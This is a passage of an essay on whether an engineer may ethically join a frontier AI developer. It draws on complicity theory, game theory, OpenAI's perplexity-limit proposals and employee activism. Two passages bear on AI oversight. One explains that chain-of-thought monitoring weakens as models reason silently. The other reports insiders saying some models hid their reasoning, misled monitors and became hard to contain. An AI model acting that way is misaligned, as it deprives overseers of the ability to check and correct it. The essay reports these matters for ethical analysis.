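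She can also take on some responsibility for what happened before she joined. Kutz cautiously suggests that a person may become an accomplice after the fact by ratifying a wrong. An engineer who tells her friends that the company was always right to race would be closer to ratifying it than one who says it shouldn't have raced.

A defender may reply that rivals already put everyone at risk, so people wouldn't be safe even if the engineer quit. If the careful developer dropped out, they would face a 15 per cent risk instead of 13. This is a good answer to someone who says "I would be safe if it weren't for you", but it doesn't give the engineer permission to add a risk of her own. If ten factories are poisoning a river, the owner of an eleventh can't defend himself by pointing at the other ten. He could if opening his factory made the river cleaner, but he would have to show how much cleaner,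 and that this was enough to excuse his own poison. The engineer has to show the same about her work, and what counts as enough still depends on whether the surgeon's standard or the stricter one applies.

### Which jobs each view allows

Kutz, Gardner, and Lepora and Goodin write mainly about who must answer for a wrong, so deciding whether a job is permissible also requires an account of what justifies taking part. The table is based on the assumption that the developer's racing is wrong, or at least part of a wrong that the industry commits together.

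| View | Pretraining researcher | Interpretability researcher | Office cook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kutz | Accountable, so she needs a justification | Accountable, but her work may supply the justification | Accountable only if knowing participation is enough |
| Gardner | Permitted if she takes the job to prevent worse wrongs, and it does | The same, and easier to satisfy | Permitted, since ordinary reasons justify so small a contribution |
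| Lepora and Goodin | Seriously complicit, perhaps a co-principal | Slightly complicit, and probably choosing a lesser evil | Hardly to blame |
| Formal and material cooperation | Forbidden if building the system is itself the wrong | Permitted for a serious reason | Permitted for her wages |
| Williams | Wrong if she has built her life around opposing the work | Permitted if it expresses her commitment | Permitted unless she shares George's kind of commitment |
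| Consequentialism | Permitted if no alternative does more good | The same | The same |
| Lesser-evil justification, strict standard | Forbidden on the figures above | Borderline on the figures above | Forbidden if the standard applies to her at all |

The last entry for the cook looks like a mistake. If her meals help the whole company equally, she contributes to its push in the same proportion of good to harm as the pretraining researcher, and 1.1 is far too low. The same reasoning would forbid anyone to sell the company electricity or clean its windows. The easiest way to avoid this is to apply the strict standard only to people who contribute substantially and are hard to replace. A developer can quickly find another cook, so the cook's effect on the race is close to zero. The pretraining researcher can't use the same exemption unless she thinks her employer could replace her as easily,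 and in that case she couldn't claim most of the good she expects to do either.

Most of these views allow the interpretability job if the research is useful, but far fewer allow the pretraining job. To justify taking it, an engineer can appeal to consequentialism, follow Gardner and take the job to prevent something worse, or defend the surgeon's standard against people who say they would refuse the operation. Each of these justifications depends on her being right that the job does more good than harm.

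## Whether "it will happen anyway" is a good reason

People who defend taking a capabilities job usually start by treating the race as fixed. Premise 2, that the race will go on whether or not the engineer joins, is almost certainly true as a prediction about one engineer. But people often put it as "it will happen anyway", which can mean at least three things:

- Someone else will do my job.
- Some other company will build it.
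- Nobody can stop it.

Suppose 500 people could fill 100 pretraining jobs. If one of them refuses an offer, the companies can hire from the other 499. If 450 refuse, half the jobs stay empty. Each of the 500 can therefore correctly say "someone else will do my job," but this stops being true if enough of them refuse. The same goes for companies. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and OpenAI and Google can each say something similar about their two rivals. If all three stopped, the developers behind them would need months to catch up and would have less to copy.

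"Nobody can stop it" could mean that no single person, company or government can stop the race, or that they couldn't stop it even together. The first claim is probably true, but it doesn't imply the second. The danger is unavoidable only if the second is true, and the ease of replacing one engineer or one company is no evidence for it.

Even if the prediction is true, it isn't a reason to take part. Someone who says a house will burn down anyway may have answered an objection to bringing petrol, but she hasn't given a reason to bring it. The engineer still needs premises 3 and 4 to provide a reason for taking part.

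### Parfit on harm that people do together

The philosopher Derek Parfit considered acts that make no difference in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter makes a difference. If only the effects of each separate act mattered, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd.

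Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Suppose two killers shoot a man at the same time, and either shot alone would have killed him. The people who together harm him are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. A passer-by isn't in that group, because the man would have lived if just the two killers had not fired. Unlike Kutz, Parfit didn't require a shared project, so the killers could be strangers. His case also differs from Glover's, in which bandits each steal a few beans.

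The smallest group is harder to identify in the AI race. If all the pretraining researchers at the leading developers refused to work, the next models wouldn't appear for a long time, so they seem to qualify. But the people who make the most advanced chips could also halt progress by refusing. Parfit wrote as if there were only one such group, and here there are at least two. Both probably bear some responsibility, although the engineer could fairly object that the principle then covers many people.

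She could also object that what a group ought to do gives her no duty if she can't influence the group. She can refuse to work on the model, but she can't make hundreds of strangers refuse too. Drivers doing 80 miles an hour on a foggy motorway all ought to slow to 50, but if one of them does so alone, the lorry behind will hit her. The drivers together are doing something wrong, yet each may be right to keep up with the traffic.

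This is a good objection, but it doesn't excuse the killers, who couldn't influence each other either. The driver has a reason to keep going, because slowing down alone would cause a crash. Each killer can say only that his shot changed nothing, and Parfit's case shows that this isn't enough. So an engineer who defends her job by saying that she changes nothing is arguing like one of the killers. If she says that refusing would make things worse, she is arguing like the driver, but then she has to show that it would. The driver should also slow down as soon as the lorry does, and shouldn't oppose a speed limit.

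### Two kinds of race

Game theorists would ask what each developer gains by racing. The table gives invented payoffs for two games, listing developer A's payoff first and developer B's second.

| What they do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B slows down | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A slows down, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

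In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing, whatever B does. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had slowed down. A promise from B to slow down doesn't help, because A would still gain by racing if it believed the promise.

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. Here A would rather slow down if B does, and races only because it fears that B will race. If A thinks B has a 60 per cent chance of slowing down, slowing down is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A and racing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. At 40 per cent the values are 1.2 and 1.4, so A races. Slowing down is better for A when that chance is above 50 per cent, so enough assurance about B can end the race without any penalty for racing.

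The more developers there are, the harder it is for each to be confident that the others will slow down. Suppose a third developer joins the stag hunt, and slowing down is better than racing only if all three do it. If A thinks each rival has a 70 per cent chance of slowing down, independently of the other, the chance that both will is 49 per cent. A should now race, although it would have slowed down against either rival alone.

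Developers may be playing different games depending on how they value winning a fast race. A company that mainly wants the market is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that expects a rushed victory to endanger everyone, itself included, may be in a stag hunt. OpenAI talks as if it were in a stag hunt. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

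But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say much the same, since it gains when its rivals slow down. A penalty avoids this problem. If racing costs a developer more than 1 point in fines or lost business, slowing down is the better choice in both games, whatever the other developer does. This requires someone who can detect and punish racing.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Some people think two developers could escape a prisoner's dilemma without a penalty if they reason in the same way. Suppose B is an exact copy of A. Whatever A decides, B will decide too, so A can expect each of them to get 3 if it slows down and 1 if it doesn't, and it should slow down. On this view, a person should choose as if she were setting a policy for everyone whose reasoning resembles hers.

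B needn't be an exact copy of A for slowing down to be the better choice. If B has a 70 per cent chance of deciding as A does, slowing down is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and racing is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9. Racing becomes better once the chance drops below two-thirds.

Critics answer that A's decision doesn't cause B's, so A would get one more point by racing whatever B has decided. Defenders reply that copies get 1 point each if they accept this argument and 3 each if they reject it. Philosophers still disagree about which side is right.

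Carlsmith didn't think this kind of reasoning should lead Anthropic to stop, because some developers seem determined to press ahead whatever the others do. Their decisions don't depend on reasoning like Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't set a policy for them. He allowed that some theories might tell Anthropic to follow the policy these developers would adopt if they had wiser views, but he found that less natural.

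Carlsmith's reply works against the idea that if Anthropic stopped, everyone would in effect be stopping, but Anthropic's reasoning might still match that of some rivals. If the three leading developers reasoned alike and the nearest developer determined to race was a year behind, the three could slow down for much of that year before it caught up. Carlsmith was also writing in November 2025. A year later OpenAI was proposing limits of its own, which makes it harder to count OpenAI among the developers that would race regardless.

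The reply is weaker still when applied to engineers. Companies differ in their owners, finances and position in the race, but engineers who worry about AI have often studied the same subjects and read the same essays and careers advice. 1,386 employees signed the same statement about the pressure not to slow down alone. If an engineer accepts a pretraining job because somebody else would do it, hundreds of others may be accepting for the same reason, possibly including the person who would otherwise have taken that job.

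In the earlier example of a developer with 2,000 researchers, one average researcher brought progress forward by less than two hours a year. If a tenth of the researchers at every developer refused for the same reason as the engineer, and so did their potential replacements, every developer would advance about 4 per cent more slowly, losing about 15 days a year. None would gain on the others, so the engineer couldn't object that refusing had put a worse developer in the lead.

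The result may be different if the people who reason like her mostly work for the careful developer, because then only that developer loses 15 days. If its chance of winning falls from 40 to 38 per cent, and the risk is still 10 per cent if it wins and 15 per cent if its rival does, the total risk rises by 0.001. If a year of extra time lowers the risk by 0.02, the race would have to be delayed by about 18 days to offset that rise. The refusals delay it by 15 days at most, so refusing as a group would do slight harm. Carlsmith acknowledged that safety-minded people are concentrated at Anthropic, so this version may be closer to the truth for those who share his views.

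People who think alike also don't always choose alike. In 1983 the writer Douglas Hofstadter invited twenty friends, most of them used to this kind of puzzle, to play a prisoner's dilemma against one another without conferring. He hoped they would see that they were all reasoning about the same problem and cooperate, but fourteen defected. The engineer would do better to ask other people what they would do than to guess from their resemblance to her. Engineers could, for instance, sign a pledge to refuse certain work, which would take effect only when enough people at every leading developer had signed. No signatory would then have to act alone, and the careful developer wouldn't lose its staff while its rivals kept theirs.

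### OpenAI's proposals for shared limits

The claim that some other company will build it anyway was easier to make when no company was offering to accept binding rules. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI began to make such offers, mostly through its chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted those standards to be mandatory and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

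The same essay contains a company's version of the engineer's argument. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he didn't think researchers collectively should greatly accelerate this work. He thought the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI, but warned that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

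In November he suggested a way to define a limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. To score the model, a researcher takes the probability p that it gave to each token that really came next and calculates

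log-perplexity = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^(log-perplexity).

Better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. It would be as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

This number matters to Pachocki because OpenAI's main way of checking for misbehaviour is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. As pretraining improves, models can do more without writing anything out, so the people monitoring them see less. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI's model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when the company reached a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't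 know which ones. He proposed that developers commit to common limits and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

The measure has serious weaknesses. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki conceded that developers test on different data, that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go. It also misses the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models became far more capable. A company could therefore stop at a perplexity limit and put all its computing power into reinforcement learning.

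Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 70, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their averages are 0.70 and 0.50. A limit of 0.6 would stop the second model and let the first continue. Developers can avoid this by dividing the total by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens, as Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested. Microsoft has already published a figure for its own model, using OpenAI's test data.

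On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit, it has two principles. The first is that developers should accept a limit on how much smarter than people their systems may become, since even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. This limit could rise over time. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold. For the first threshold, that would mainly mean showing that people can still monitor the models. The proposal would pace AI development rather than stop it, as the essay also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

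Neither proposal is ready to sign. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki named no first limit and no date, and Altman called his own proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, he also took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. An engineer can reasonably conclude that companies are negotiating how to slow down, but she can't yet count on them to agree.

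### Talks between governments

A limit that only American companies accept would leave China out, and a voluntary one would last only as long as every company kept to it. Pachocki wants governments to make international coordination a top priority, and the employees who signed the July statement asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Shengjia Zhao wrote in a comment alongside the signatures to *Pacing the Frontier* that this works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

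Governments have done much less than that. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about superintelligence, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel helps officials after something goes wrong, and a dialogue may lead to an agreement later, but neither limits what anyone may train. The Straits Times expects the Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, to press for AI safety rules, but Donald Trump opposes broad restrictions and could veto them.

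An enforceable international limit therefore still looks unlikely in the next year or so, but a partial agreement among the leading American developers looks more likely than it did when Carlsmith wrote. Such an agreement would be worth having even without China if it delayed the American companies by less than their lead over Chinese developers.

### What the excuse still covers

If agreement were impossible, the engineer could treat her rivals' progress as fixed and ask only how to limit the damage. She can't do that to the same extent during negotiations, because her employer is one of the parties. If a company rejects a limit its rivals would have accepted, neither it nor its employees can still claim that the rivals would have built the system anyway.

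Believing that agreement is impossible can also help make it impossible, as in the stag hunt, where A races only because it doubts that B will cooperate. So when developers tell their staff that the race is inevitable, they can make agreement less likely.

In the two-developer model, an employer's attitude to an agreement can affect the risk more than its improved chance of winning does. The total risk was 13 per cent, and the careful developer lowered it by half a percentage point, before counting any lost time, when it raised its chance of winning from 40 to 50 per cent. Suppose a shared limit would bring the risk down to 5 per cent, and the careful developer's opposition would halve the chance of getting one. If that chance was 2 per cent without its opposition, opposing the limit adds 0.08 points of risk, far less than the half-point it removed. If the chance was 30 per cent, opposing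 the limit adds 1.2 points, more than twice what it removed. The two effects are equal when the chance is 12.5 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that premise 3 should cover more than how carefully a developer would handle its own models. A company with better safeguards could still be the worse one to work for if it made an agreement less likely. Zarkesh thinks this has happened at Anthropic. He calls its views of its competitors and of China "dogmatic and hawkish" and blames those views for slowing cooperation between companies and between countries. He also expects any agreement to need some trust, because some cases will be unclear even with outside evaluators, and each company will have to believe the others are trying to keep to the spirit of the deal.

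Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a clearly better record. Amodei has called for a legal speed limit that would bind Anthropic. But Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do, and Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a specific measure to use instead of perplexity. He also quotes its stock-market filing, which told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". OpenAI has published its perplexity figures, and says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But it has proposed a measure that may suit it, and hasn't said what limit it would accept.

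Anthropic has an excuse for not publishing its own perplexity figures yet. Mowshowitz explains that securities law limits what it can safely disclose until 14 December, following its stock-market listing. If it publishes comparable figures soon after then, or proposes a better measure and a number that would bind it, the engineer will have some evidence that her employer is helping. If it does neither and keeps citing its rivals as the reason for its speed, she should give "some other company will build it" much less weight when deciding whether to take the job.

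## Speaking up, changing the company and leaving it

If the engineer takes the job and her employer then rejects a limit that its rivals would accept, she can argue against the decision from inside. Many people who defend these jobs rely on this kind of influence, expecting a developer that employs many worried people to behave better than one that worried people avoid. Employees have sometimes changed what technology companies do, but they have won some kinds of argument much more often than others.

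### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such influence in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. For an employee, exit means resigning, and voice can be anything from a private word with a manager to an open letter.

Managers have more reason to listen to people who might leave. But if leaving is too easy, people go without complaining. Hirschman saw this happen to the Nigerian railways, which lost freight to lorries and didn't improve. The state covered their losses, so losing customers put little pressure on them to improve, and the customers who left were the ones who would have complained most forcefully. A developer with rich investors could be in the same position if the few employees who object to racing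 resign quietly and it replaces them.

Loyalty, by which Hirschman meant attachment to the organisation, stops people from leaving at the first disappointment and gives them time to argue. A loyal employee's threat to resign also carries weight because managers know she would hate to leave. But they can ignore her if she is so loyal that she would never resign.

Hirschman saw a further difficulty with organisations that harm everybody. Someone who stops buying a bad car is free of it, but an official who resigns from a government fighting a bad war still has to live with the war. He may therefore stay to prevent something worse, and feel more strongly that he must stay as the war gets worse. Hirschman had in mind American officials who disliked the Vietnam War but didn't resign over it. The engineer could reason as they did, since resigning wouldn't protect her from a catastrophe. She would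 then have more reason to stay as her employer became more dangerous, which makes sense only if she has enough influence to reduce the danger.

Employees of AI developers may soon lose influence. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), relaying a CNN report, quotes a researcher who had recently left a leading company and expected recursive self-improvement to weaken the staff's bargaining power, because models would be able to do many of their jobs. This affects when an employee should resign. Suppose an engineer's public resignation today would have a 5 per cent chance of changing an important decision, and a year of arguing from inside would have a 1 per cent chance. If resigning will work just as well next year, she should argue for a year first, for a total chance of about 6 per cent. If it will work only half as well by then, waiting gives her about 3.5 per cent, so she should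 resign now. The decisions may matter more next year, but by then the company may no longer need her.

### Rotblat, Franck and Szilard

The scientists who built the atomic bomb faced similar choices. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, feared that Germany would make a bomb first and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. He joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. Late that year James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, told him that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. Rotblat wrote in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that after this news he no longer had a purpose at Los Alamos, and he left in December. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

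He recalled that colleagues who stayed were mostly curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers.

Some of those who stayed at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee led by the physicist James Franck argued against a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, and warned that using it without notice would lead to an arms race. Within days, four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the United States to look into such a weapon, then collected 70 signatures for a petition to President Truman. The signatories asked him not to use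 the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on terms published in detail. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back, and Truman probably never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

By that stage the scientists had little leverage. Szilard's final petition is dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test. Even if all 70 signatories had resigned that day, the army could still have dropped the bombs. They might have had more influence a year earlier, when the project still depended on their work, but few of them were objecting then. After the war, scientists from the project campaigned successfully for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States, but they didn't prevent the arms race that Franck's committee had predicted.

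Rotblat didn't stop the bomb either. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving and said he was worried about his wife in Poland, so nobody could follow his example. But he gave later scientists a good test for whether to stay on a dangerous project, which is whether their reason for joining still holds.

The test was easier for him than it would be for the engineer. Germany was either building a bomb or not, and he knew someone who could tell him. If she joins because "our rivals would be worse", she may never get news that clearly removes that reason, since some rival will probably always be worse. She could make her reason more specific before she starts. If she is joining because OpenAI would never accept a shared limit, she should reconsider when OpenAI offers one. If she expects her employer to use its lead for safety work, she should look at what it did the last time it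 had a lead.

The engineer might also find a new reason to stay when her original one no longer holds. Physicists who joined the Manhattan Project because of Germany and stayed because of Japan did this, and their new reason may have been a good one. But by applying Rotblat's test, they would at least have noticed that it was new. If the engineer notices the same change, she can ask whether she would accept the job today for the new reason alone.

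### What staff have won

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons. The staff had changed Google's conduct for several years, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir, and in February 2025 Google dropped the ban on weapons from its principles.

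OpenAI's staff made a much bigger threat in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees said they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the directors brought him back and resigned. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, which his dismissal had put in doubt. This is probably the clearest case of AI workers getting what they asked for, and they used their power to defeat the only people who could overrule the chief executive. Anyone who defends working at an AI company because staff can influence it from within therefore also has to assume that the staff will want restraint.

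By 2026 more employees were speaking up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses leaked internal messages to describe the dispute that followed. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026) reported that employees warned managers that talented colleagues might leave for Anthropic. In Hirschman's terms, a competitor with a better reputation made the threat of exit believable. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Brockman cancelled the second half of the donation and called the group a "distraction" for OpenAI.

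But he had already paid the first half. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm had given another $50 million, so the staff had cut these donors' expected contribution from $100 million to $75 million. Three weeks later the group was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

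Researchers also claim some credit for changes in OpenAI's lobbying. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill requiring independent audits. She attributes the researchers' power to their scarcity. Companies have offered the most sought-after ones pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives must embrace safety and regulation to keep such people. But an OpenAI spokesperson said the company based its positions on what it saw in its own technology, and Curi's other sources pointed to political pressure and the summer's accidents. The staff were probably pushing for changes that executives already had other reasons to make.

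The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026 is even harder to assess, because it asked for so little. Signing it was fairly safe, since no company could easily fire 1,386 employees from across the industry, but it was also a much weaker step than threatening to resign. By September some employees were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

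Employees gave a more alarming warning anonymously on 24 November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests, those models had become difficult or even impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it. Some insiders thought the companies should keep such models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that a model can be dangerous even if nobody outside the company uses it, and that Anthropic was prepared to accept costly delays. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements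 that could delay releases.

Six days later the leaders of both companies called for limits on AI, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. But Mills's article did not prompt Anthropic's main concession, the delay in pretraining, which the company had disclosed a month earlier in its prospectus of 26 October. Employees may have argued for the delay in private, but there is no public evidence that they caused it.

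Employees have mostly won disputes over things that a company can give up while continuing to race, such as a military contract, a donation or its position on a bill. Staff objections have not stopped a frontier training run in any publicly known case. An engineer therefore has some precedent for expecting to soften her employer's lobbying, but none for expecting to change how fast it develops AI.

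### Three people who left

Jan Leike led a team at OpenAI that researched how to control AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. Less than two weeks later he joined Anthropic to do the same kind of research.

In the earlier model of two developers, a move like this isn't the obvious choice for a safety researcher who loses faith in an employer, though people often treat it as one. If the careful developer has a 40 per cent chance of winning, research that makes only one company's models safer is useful 40 per cent of the time there and 60 per cent of the time at its rival. A researcher should therefore move to the careful developer only if her work at the rival would be less than two-thirds as effective as it would be there. Leike's complaint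 about computing power suggests that his work at his former employer might have been below that threshold. Where he works matters less if he publishes his results and other companies use them.

Two people who left Anthropic in 2026 took different routes.

| | Mrinank Sharma, February | Jacob Coxon, September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Led research on safeguards | Researched how to train models |
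| Time in the industry | Two years at Anthropic | Three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic |
| Main reason | It is hard to act on one's values, in a world facing several crises | Both companies are racing towards self-improving superintelligence |
| Complaint about Anthropic | Constant pressure to set aside what matters most | Staff understand the risk but are determined to get there first |
| Afterwards | Announced a period of silence and hoped to study poetry | Answered questions in public and promised to give away his shares |

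Mrinank Sharma's *Why I Left Anthropic* praises his colleagues' kindness and integrity and says he achieved what he came to do, including putting defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism into use. It names no decision that Anthropic should have made differently. Some journalists made the letter sound more specific than it was. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* listed the industry's "sycophancy" among his fears for the world, but the letter mentions sycophancy only as something he had studied. Two weeks after his last day, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, though nobody outside the company can tell whether he had expected this.

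Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Coxon as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly", an accusation that others could confirm or deny. Two senior employees who were staying at Anthropic then supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science and is one of the people whose choice Carlsmith defended, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks wrote that researchers can nudge models towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them, and that more senior employees are more worried.

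According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The Irish Times reports that employees at several developers then urged their executives to pause. One Anthropic employee told colleagues that Coxon had said publicly what they had all been saying privately. Amodei published his call to slow down four days after Coxon resigned, but he may have been writing it already, and the attack on Hugging Face had frightened people well before then. Timing probably explains much of Coxon's effect, since Sharma had left five months before that attack.

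Coxon had also worked on the race itself, so readers couldn't dismiss him as a safety specialist defending his own department. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* noted in November that he had promised to donate his shares. That makes it harder to suspect him of seeking money, although resigning can also bring attention.

### What employees are free to say

Sharma wrote two internal documents about Anthropic, one on strengthening its safety mission through transparency and accountability. He says he would like to share them but can't because he signed confidentiality agreements. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an employee who published security flaws or training methods could make the world more dangerous. But secrecy often prevents people who say they are alarmed from showing why.

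Non-disparagement terms forbid criticism even when it reveals no secrets. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting there, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the practice, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Anthropic had used such terms in some of its own agreements, and said in July 2024 that it was removing them.

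In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn about AI. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried them was legal. A California law in force since January 2026 partly fills this gap. It covers only employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Sharma would probably have qualified, but an engineer on a pretraining team might not. The law protects covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate, but this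 law doesn't protect them if they give the same information to a newspaper.

Federal law protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a regulator, Congress or a supervisor, and since Anthropic's listing this has also covered its staff. An employee could use this law to report that the company had misled investors about its safeguards, but it wouldn't help her if Anthropic had told investors the truth about a reckless plan.

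An employee can lose her job when it is unclear whether company policy protects her. On 1 October OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026) cites a Bloomberg source who said the three had shared material with an outside group that evaluates AI. OpenAI's policy, dated January 2026, forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith and lets staff go to regulators, police or legislators without telling the company first, but it also treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information as a breach. Outsiders can't tell which part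 of the policy applied without knowing what the three shared and with whom.

Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports the researchers' reply, in which they denied being the source of an article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model and argued that the abrupt dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising safety concerns. OpenAI said that it had found a more serious breach of trust than their letter described, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Even if OpenAI is right, a colleague who can't see the evidence may become more careful about what she says. This could be why the people who spoke to Mills in November wanted anonymity. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes congressman Greg Casar as saying that Americans deserve to hear from these employees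 directly. If they testified, he could question them and check their claims, which he can't do with unnamed sources.

### What a respected employee tells the public by staying

An employee can influence public opinion without saying anything. If a researcher whom people trust on AI risk joins a developer, those people may reasonably conclude that the developer is trustworthy. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer is trustworthy, and believes the researcher would have a 60 per cent chance of joining if it is and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. If he learns that she has joined, he should raise his estimate to 75 per cent.

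He would be mistaken if she reasons like Carlsmith, who thought that good safety work can justify a job even at a harmful institution. If there was a 50 per cent chance that she would have joined the untrustworthy developer, he should raise his estimate only to about 55 per cent. He doesn't know how she made her decision, so she is the person who can correct him.

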